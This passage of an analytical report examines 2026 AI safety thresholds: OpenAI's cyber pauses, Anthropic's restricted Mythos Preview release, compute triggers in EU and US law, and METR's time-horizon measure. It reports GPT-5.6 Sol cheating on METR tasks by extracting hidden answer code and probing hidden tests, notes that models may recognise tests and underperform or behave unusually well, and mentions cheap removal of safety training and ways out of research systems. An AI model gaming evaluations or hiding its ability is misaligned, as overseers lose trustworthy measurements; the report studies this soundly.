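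*GPT-6 Astra*, a sceptical reading of the system card on the forum LessWrong, doubts that the pauses matter much, because if OpenAI can train a successor largely within a week, it can soon make up any lost time. That is a good objection to judging a pause by its length, but a short pause can still be worthwhile if people use it to find and repair faults. OpenAI did this in September, and 11 days was enough to uncover several ways out of its research systems.

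The July attack makes the threshold's contribution hard to measure. OpenAI was already tightening security when the first worrying results for Astra arrived, and the broadest pauses followed incidents. Without the attack, the cyber threshold might have led to a much milder response. An incident is easier to act on than a test score because nobody has to argue about whether it happened, but by then someone has already been attacked.

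OpenAI's next Critical model caused less disruption. On 5 November, OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which specialises in finding security flaws and developing attacks that exploit them. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved customers of its security programme within weeks. Under the 2025 framework, a Critical rating had meant a halt until OpenAI specified adequate safeguards, but by November 2026 it mainly determined which customers could use the model.

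## Claude Mythos Preview and restriction by access

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, but offered it only to organisations it had chosen because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Sixteen days later OpenAI publicly released a model of roughly similar ability. Anthropic acted on its own judgement, and its response was stricter than OpenAI's, which followed a written threshold. Restricting a model's release had a precedent in 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it feared people would use it to produce misleading text.

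### Who got access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. They were to use the model for defensive work. It cost $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

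Anthropic restricted access to the model to give defenders a head start. It said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In the announcement, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), the company said it expected such abilities to spread before long, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely".

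On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each organisation first had to meet the company's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

### GPT-5.5 and the missing threshold

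OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the level that requires adequate safeguards before release. In OpenAI's hardest internal test, the model spent days looking for flaws in widely used, well-defended software such as browsers. It found promising bugs but could not turn them into a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI took this as evidence that the model was High but not Critical.

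OpenAI restricted certain uses of GPT-5.5 instead of the whole model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to write a demonstration attack for a publicly known flaw. The ordinary version refuses or offers a safer way to check for the flaw. The version for verified defenders writes the attack but will not run it against a live system. A third version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, will also run the attack against a live system, but it is limited to a small group of defenders under stronger checks. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less, not to be more capable.

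Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compare the two launches in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They credit OpenAI with a working commitment because a stated trigger led to documented safeguards. They write that Anthropic's policy required nothing because it had no cyber threshold.

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that the ability to automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". It dropped the cyber category in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Anthropic kept testing its models' cyber abilities, but only as a warning indicator.

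Their account of OpenAI is slightly oversimplified. OpenAI had treated its leading models as High since GPT-5.3-Codex in February, so it gave GPT-5.5 the same label and added new tests chiefly to rule out Critical. The High level also never required OpenAI to keep a model from the public. It set a minimum that outsiders could hold the company to. Anthropic went well beyond that minimum, but nobody could have predicted this from its policy. Selling Mythos Preview to everyone would not have broken any of Anthropic's written cyber commitments.

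Mythos Preview may also have been more dangerous relative to GPT-5.5 than the comparison implies, which could explain some of the difference in caution. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in building working attacks, though its lead in finding flaws was less clear. GPT-5.5 had fallen short at building attacks in OpenAI's test.

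### What the network range measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview.

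The last column below gives the exact 95% confidence interval for each model's underlying success rate, calculated from the reported counts.

| Model | Where reported | Attempts finished | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | AISI, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's system card, 23 April | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | AISI, May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
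| GPT-5.5 | AISI, May | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

Anterola and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. The 6 comes from the newer checkpoint, not the model Anthropic restricted in April. They cite OpenAI's system card for the 2, but the figure there is 1. The results published in April were 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview and 1 of 10 for GPT-5.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few attempts.

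The range is also easier than most real targets because it has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Anterola and colleagues propose using this range as a trigger for every company. Any model that finished it even once within a fixed token budget would need stronger safeguards. Both models would have met that condition in April. A threshold between "none" and "some" is clear in the same way that Schelling found "no gas" clear, and a company would find it harder to dispute than a 5% pass mark.

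However, a single lucky run could still trip the wire, which the proposal is meant to prevent. It requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, but with the exact method the paper specifies, any success meets that requirement. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model whose true success rate is 5% would trip the wire in 40% of ten-attempt tests (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92% of fifty-attempt tests. The paper says testers should fix the number of attempts in advance, and a common threshold would have to specify that number.

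### From Mythos to Fable

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, it wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. A week later it published a system card for two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It used the Fable line to release Mythos-level ability more widely, with safeguards that block or weaken the model's help in risky areas. Either the company had finished the safeguards it described very quickly, or it had settled for weaker ones.

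The American government intervened almost at once, ordering Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching the models off for every customer. Anthropic understood that the government believed it had learned of a bypass, but the government's letter gave no specifics. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations.

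By November Anthropic restricted access mostly through safeguards, much as OpenAI did. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for the Mythos version, and Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. The price had fallen to $8 and $40 per million tokens. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking exercises from the security company Irregular, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards removed, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had limited to a small set of organisations, scored 61.7%. Opus 5.5 customers were by then using a model with more hacking ability than Mythos 5.1, and only the safeguards kept them from using that ability.

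### What the months were worth

A restriction of this kind limits access to a model's capabilities only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February on short tasks, but on the network range it matched only a model from the previous November.

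A lag of 4 to 7 months from 7 April would have ended between early August and early November. The institute cautioned that its estimate did not predict when open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June. A later joint British and American test, reported by The Decoder, found the open-weight Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking. Defenders may therefore have had longer than the average lag implied, but they can't expect the cost of running the models to protect them afterwards. AISI put the cost of one full attempt at the range at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that gets less far.

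Anthropic's restriction prevented misuse through its own service during this window, but it did not create the whole window. Open models would have lagged behind even if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone, because customers would still not have had the weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch led to no catastrophe. This is some evidence that OpenAI's milder approach was adequate, though it covers less than two months. It is of little use for judging a release without safeguards, because GPT-5.5 had them.

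Defenders did use the time, and by June Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, by Anthropic's count. Many also used the model to write repairs and check new software before release. Anthropic did not report how many flaws had been fixed, but it named checking, disclosing and repairing them as the bottleneck. If maintainers could repair 1,500 a month (an invented figure), 4,000 of the 10,000 would remain after four months and none after seven. At that pace, the difference between the two ends of the institute's estimate would matter a great deal.

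Finding new flaws in major software also does little to protect the organisations whose networks most resemble the simulated one. The institute built that network around unpatched programs, poor configuration and reused passwords. A small firm with those problems benefits from a fix by Apple or Microsoft only if it installs the update, and it also needs the basic precautions that the institute recommended alongside its results.

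Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access through an API to a model at the level of Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm worldwide. To estimate the harm under restricted access, they multiply this figure by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access and smaller for restricted access. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require cutting exposure to about 1.5% of the public level (1 ÷ 67.9).

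That calculation depends on the paper's assumptions about attackers and on an estimate of global cybercrime losses that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the low end of that range, the permitted exposure rises to about 7%. The calculation also leaves out any benefit to defenders. The more useful result is a list of things to audit, such as how often a false identity gets through vetting and how often accounts are stolen. A short list of approved customers offers limited protection if attackers can take over one of their accounts.

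### Who decides who is protected

Glasswing let one company, Anthropic, decide which banks, hospitals and software makers got the best available defence first. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and also sold access to the model through their cloud services, which raises the suspicion that commercial ties influenced who got access. Anthropic's two announcements describe no way for a rejected organisation to appeal. In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but only about 200 were in the programme or joining it.

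The best reply is that the protection extends beyond the partners. When the maintainers of a browser fix a flaw, everyone who updates the browser benefits, so it makes sense to start with the most widely shared software. Someone also has to choose the partners in any limited release. A government might have a better claim to make that choice, but the June directive showed little accountability. The letter arrived in the early evening, gave few reasons and cut off customers everywhere. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

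That reply is a better argument for a small first group than for letting Anthropic alone choose its members. The company could have published detailed criteria and let an outside body hear complaints without slowing the first repairs. Its later verification programme at least allows security teams to apply.

The restriction also withheld benefits unrelated to hacking. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model and Anthropic's best at programming, and ordinary customers went without it for two months because a few people might misuse it. They could still use GPT-5.5 or older Claude models, so the loss was modest, and Anthropic could easily end it by releasing the model, whereas the harm from an attack would be harder to stop. This defence of the restriction weakens as the delay grows, and Anthropic had not set a date for a general release or any test that would require one.

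## Training compute as a legal trigger

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own judgement and could have lifted the restriction the same way. A law also has to bind developers with worse judgement, so lawmakers have looked for a trigger that requires little interpretation. The European Union and several American jurisdictions chose training compute.

### Why lawmakers chose it

A developer reserves computing capacity before a large training run begins, so it can estimate the run's total compute before the model exists, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation needs a model to test. Compute is also a single number that reflects both the size of the model and the amount of training data. Calculating it doesn't require testing the model, so a developer can't lower the figure by testing badly, and a model can't lower it by behaving differently under test.

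Suppose a company plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on 20 trillion tokens of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to calculate the adjustments. The total is 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just over the EU's threshold of 10^25. This estimate works for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token.

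The company can check the result against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. If each chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that rate, the same job would take 5,000 chips about 56 days.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include both methods and allow an error of 30% either way. The true figure for this model could therefore be anywhere between 0.84 and 1.56 × 10^25, and two people estimating it honestly could get results on opposite sides of the threshold. Their disagreement would still be much narrower than the one over what counts as "meaningful assistance" to a novice.

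### What each threshold sets off

| Rule | Compute trigger | Main duties | Does crossing it block release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No, though the Commission can later order a recall |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | More than 10^26 | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | No |
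| California's SB 53 (from January 2026) | More than 10^26 | Publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | No |

Under the EU rule set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. It may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't avoid the classification by citing its safeguards, because the Commission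 regards those as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of them covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market.

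President Biden set the American federal threshold in *Executive Order 14110* (2023). He also set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because even small models of this kind can be worrying. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

California kept the 10^26 compute threshold and added a revenue test. A developer above the threshold with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. This gives some legal force to promises that companies used to make voluntarily, although a company can presumably keep its bolder promises in a separate policy. Illinois has since adopted a frontier AI law too.

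Lawmakers have been much more willing to require reports than to forbid releases. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban. The European Commission's recall power comes closest to a limit on release, but the Commission has to decide to use it, and a compute figure alone would be a poor reason to do so. Other proposals would cap the computation itself or control the chips.

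### How the threshold drifts from the danger

Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so reaching a given ability takes less computation every year. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from about 3 times to about 60 times. If the gain is *g* times a year, a developer using 1/*k* as much computation can match today's model after ln *k* / ln *g* years.

Suppose one company trains a model today with 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the European threshold, and another wants to match it with 5 × 10^24, half the threshold. The second company needs training to become ten times more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, this takes ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. If it grows 60-fold each year, this takes less than seven months. The wait would be the same to match a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, above California's threshold, using 5 × 10^25, below it,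 because only the ratio matters.

The higher rate is hard to believe as a lasting trend, since three years of it would multiply efficiency by 216,000. It may hold for particular tasks or short periods. Even the lower rate is a serious problem for a fixed threshold. If efficiency triples each year, 10^25 operations would achieve as much in late 2026 as 2.7 × 10^26 did in late 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold.

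More training compute doesn't always produce a better model, even at one company. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model released earlier in 2025. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training. A legal threshold set between the two models' totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Epoch, which had to estimate because OpenAI published no totals, expected later models to use more compute again.

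The European total includes post-training but not the computation a model uses when it answers questions. Bengio and colleagues report that letting models compute for longer before they answer produces particularly large gains on complex reasoning. A customer who pays for more of this computation can get more capability from a model whose training total has not changed.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, creates another gap. The Commission tells providers to count the computation that generates private training data, including any data they throw away, but not the computation that trained the large model. The small model may therefore stay under the threshold while getting much of its ability from a model far above the threshold. New York's 2025 bill would have explicitly covered some distilled models.

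A model can also become more dangerous with almost no extra training. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for less than $200 of computation. The one-third rule spares thousands of small firms pointless paperwork, but any compute threshold high enough to do that would be too high to catch the removal of safeguards.

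### Whether to raise it or lower it

Spending on training has also risen, which pushes more models over a fixed threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. France and Germany had already pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision.

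Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what it is meant to cover. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models, and the Commission expects the required level to rise as those models improve. On that definition, 10^25 is becoming too low, because it covers models that are no longer near the frontier. But a model that can help a beginner make a biological weapon does not become safer when a better model appears. To cover models with that ability, the threshold would have to fall as training becomes more efficient. A single number can't serve both purposes for long, and the companies that want it raised have an obvious interest in defining high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models.

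The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported from a leaked internal note that the Commission had included a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year. The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which would help the Commission rely less on the threshold.

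### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these objections. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only to pick out models for closer study, and Toh and Jain call it "a floor, not a ceiling". In their scheme, dangerous-capability evaluations should count most in deciding which models need the strictest controls. A first filter doesn't have to rank models correctly, so the scheme would still work if GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, provided both were above the threshold and were then properly tested.

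The European rules largely follow this design, since crossing the threshold leads to evaluations. They also cover some of the models that the filter misses, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must consider criteria including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the computation used. The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

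The Commission could designate a distilled model, or one built with unusually efficient methods, but it has to find the model first. Only providers above the compute threshold must notify the Commission, so for models below it the Commission depends on published results, complaints and its own tests. This could take months, and designation cannot recall weights that the developer has published in the meantime.

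A filter that selects models for testing should err on the side of including too many. An unnecessary evaluation costs money, but a dangerous model that the filter misses may get no outside scrutiny. But tens of newly covered models would stretch the staff of the Commission's evaluation unit, whose size Stan (2026) gives in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI urges regulators to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That makes sense if the Commission can quickly dismiss the harmless cases. Raising the threshold would also reduce the workload, but regulators would then find more of the cheap, capable models only by chance.

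### A trigger that the public cannot see

In June 2026 the American government adopted a trigger based on what a model can do. Mondaq attributes the change to models that could on their own find and exploit serious software flaws, including Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump ordered officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and set the capability level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

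The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it and help choose the trusted partners who will use it early. The government's access lasts up to 30 days and comes before the release to those partners. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

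Measuring cyber ability directly avoids the main weakness of compute as a trigger, because a distilled model that scores high enough is covered however little compute its developer used to train it. Keeping the measure secret also means developers can't train a model to score just below the threshold, because they haven't seen the test. But they also can't plan for a secret threshold as they can for 10^25 FLOP, and outsiders can't check whether the NSA treats companies equally. Rivals can't use a hidden threshold as a focal point either, because none of them knows where the others expect to stop.

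Critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites the export controls the government imposed on Anthropic's models ten days after the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had planned open access. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

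According to the think tank, experts across the political spectrum have called the arrangement de facto licensing. But both interventions came before the framework was complete, so they are better evidence of the government's informal power than of how the new trigger works. They still suggest that a developer would be unwise to treat a request as optional. The government's request delayed the broad launch of GPT-5.6 by about 12 days, although no published threshold required it.

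## METR's time horizon as a warning indicator

Compute thresholds don't measure a model's ability, and the NSA's test of ability is secret. The best-known public measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR doesn't specify a response to any value, so the time horizon is a warning indicator. To serve as a tripwire as well, it would have to be accurate enough to settle disputes and trigger early enough to leave time for a response.

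### How METR builds the measure

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes about eight hours. A computer can score every task.

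METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours would make it a two-hour task. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. Each model then tried each task about eight times, working as an agent with software tools.

Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

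p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is how long the task takes a human. The function σ converts any number into a probability, and zero into one half. METR chooses *h* and β to fit the results. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has an *h* of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86, using natural logarithms. It should complete half of one-hour tasks, 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. That gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

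A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time, on average, on tasks that take people two hours. Models usually finish much faster than people, so the horizon does not measure how long a model works alone. The chance of success also varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

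Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability. He is right where a business is deciding whether to hand work to the model, but an attacker can often retry. Ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each would produce at least one success 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, as GPT-5's consistent failures show, but a low success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker loses little by failing.

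### From seconds to most of a day

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% time horizon of two seconds. In January 2026 METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. On this suite, GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, from August 2025, had one of 214 minutes.

The table continues the series. METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the older suite. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces values from METR's data file, gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, and Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives the one for Claude Opus 4.6.

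| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 2.7 hours | 1.3–5.8 hours | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5–66 hours | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (tested March 2026) | At least 16 hours | No reliable upper end | – |

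Estimates of how fast the horizon grows depend on the starting date. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. On the larger suite, the doubling time was 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The last figure is probably slightly too short, because in March METR corrected a statistical error that had inflated some recent horizons by up to about a quarter. The UK AI Security Institute later put the doubling time for METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, and Anthropic gave a figure of roughly four months. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon rose about 200-fold in 35 months, or one doubling every four and a half months.

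METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more robust than its estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another. METR's method also ignores people who failed a task, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, and this possible bias, which remains untested, could change the doubling time too.

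Successive doublings of the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for models than two-minute tasks. Above that range, difficulty rose steadily with length, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Models crossed the easier range between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1, at the end of 2024, so a doubling time fitted to those years could overstate later growth. So far, though, the horizon has kept doubling beyond 30 minutes.

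### Where the measure breaks down

To place a model on the scale, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few tasks left for finding the limit of its ability. Lee points out that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could therefore have been a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

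In June, GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a problem that longer tasks would not have solved. It cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. On others, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.

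METR normally counts these attempts as failures, which gave Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them raised the estimate to 71 hours but left several of the long tasks with no data. The interval then ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

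Each way of scoring measures something different. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the intended work, but it might have done so if it had been unable to cheat, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Finding a flaw in a test environment is also a real skill, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed a few weeks later. METR used the long-term trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

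On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The longer tasks may raise the 16-hour ceiling, but their lengths are estimates, so the readings will depend less on timed human work, which had made the horizon easy to interpret.

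### Tests that read too low or too high

A test can understate a model's ability if evaluators fail to draw out its best performance, a process they call elicitation. METR tries several set-ups on a small group of tasks before running the full suite, and checks that the model had enough computation to finish. A full run takes at least one or two weeks. After release, customers have months to find better methods, so a measurement that was fair at release can soon be too low.

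A model that recognises a test may also deliberately underperform or behave unusually well. METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and Apollo Research later found similar reasoning in Astra. Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassured METR, because it showed that OpenAI could catch such behaviour. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection instead of becoming more honest.

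Other errors make readings too high for predicting real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are too artificial to reveal much about automating jobs. Few of them punish mistakes or limit resources, and none involves working with other agents. METR acknowledges these differences, and its researchers found that models did worse on messier tasks, although performance improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. A model's horizon on software tasks therefore reveals little about its horizon on biology tasks.

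METR's human completion times also come from people new to the project. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. So a model with a ten-hour horizon may be doing work that an experienced insider would finish in an hour or two.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November edition of a report it began in September, gives success rates from the company's own research. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models.

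Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses these data and similar figures from Google to argue that the benchmark badly exaggerates what models can do. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure in the agents' favour. Horizons extrapolated from a general capability index are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

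Part of that gap may come from the difference between insiders and contractors. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own experienced researchers, 16 minutes of their time could correspond to between 1.3 and 4.8 hours of a contractor's. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours on METR's chart. His claim that reliability is growing slowly is better supported, since OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much less from June to October than the forecasts implied. Growth was faster at lower success rates. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of tasks they could complete at the March success rate at least roughly doubled in seven months.

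### How early a trigger has to sit

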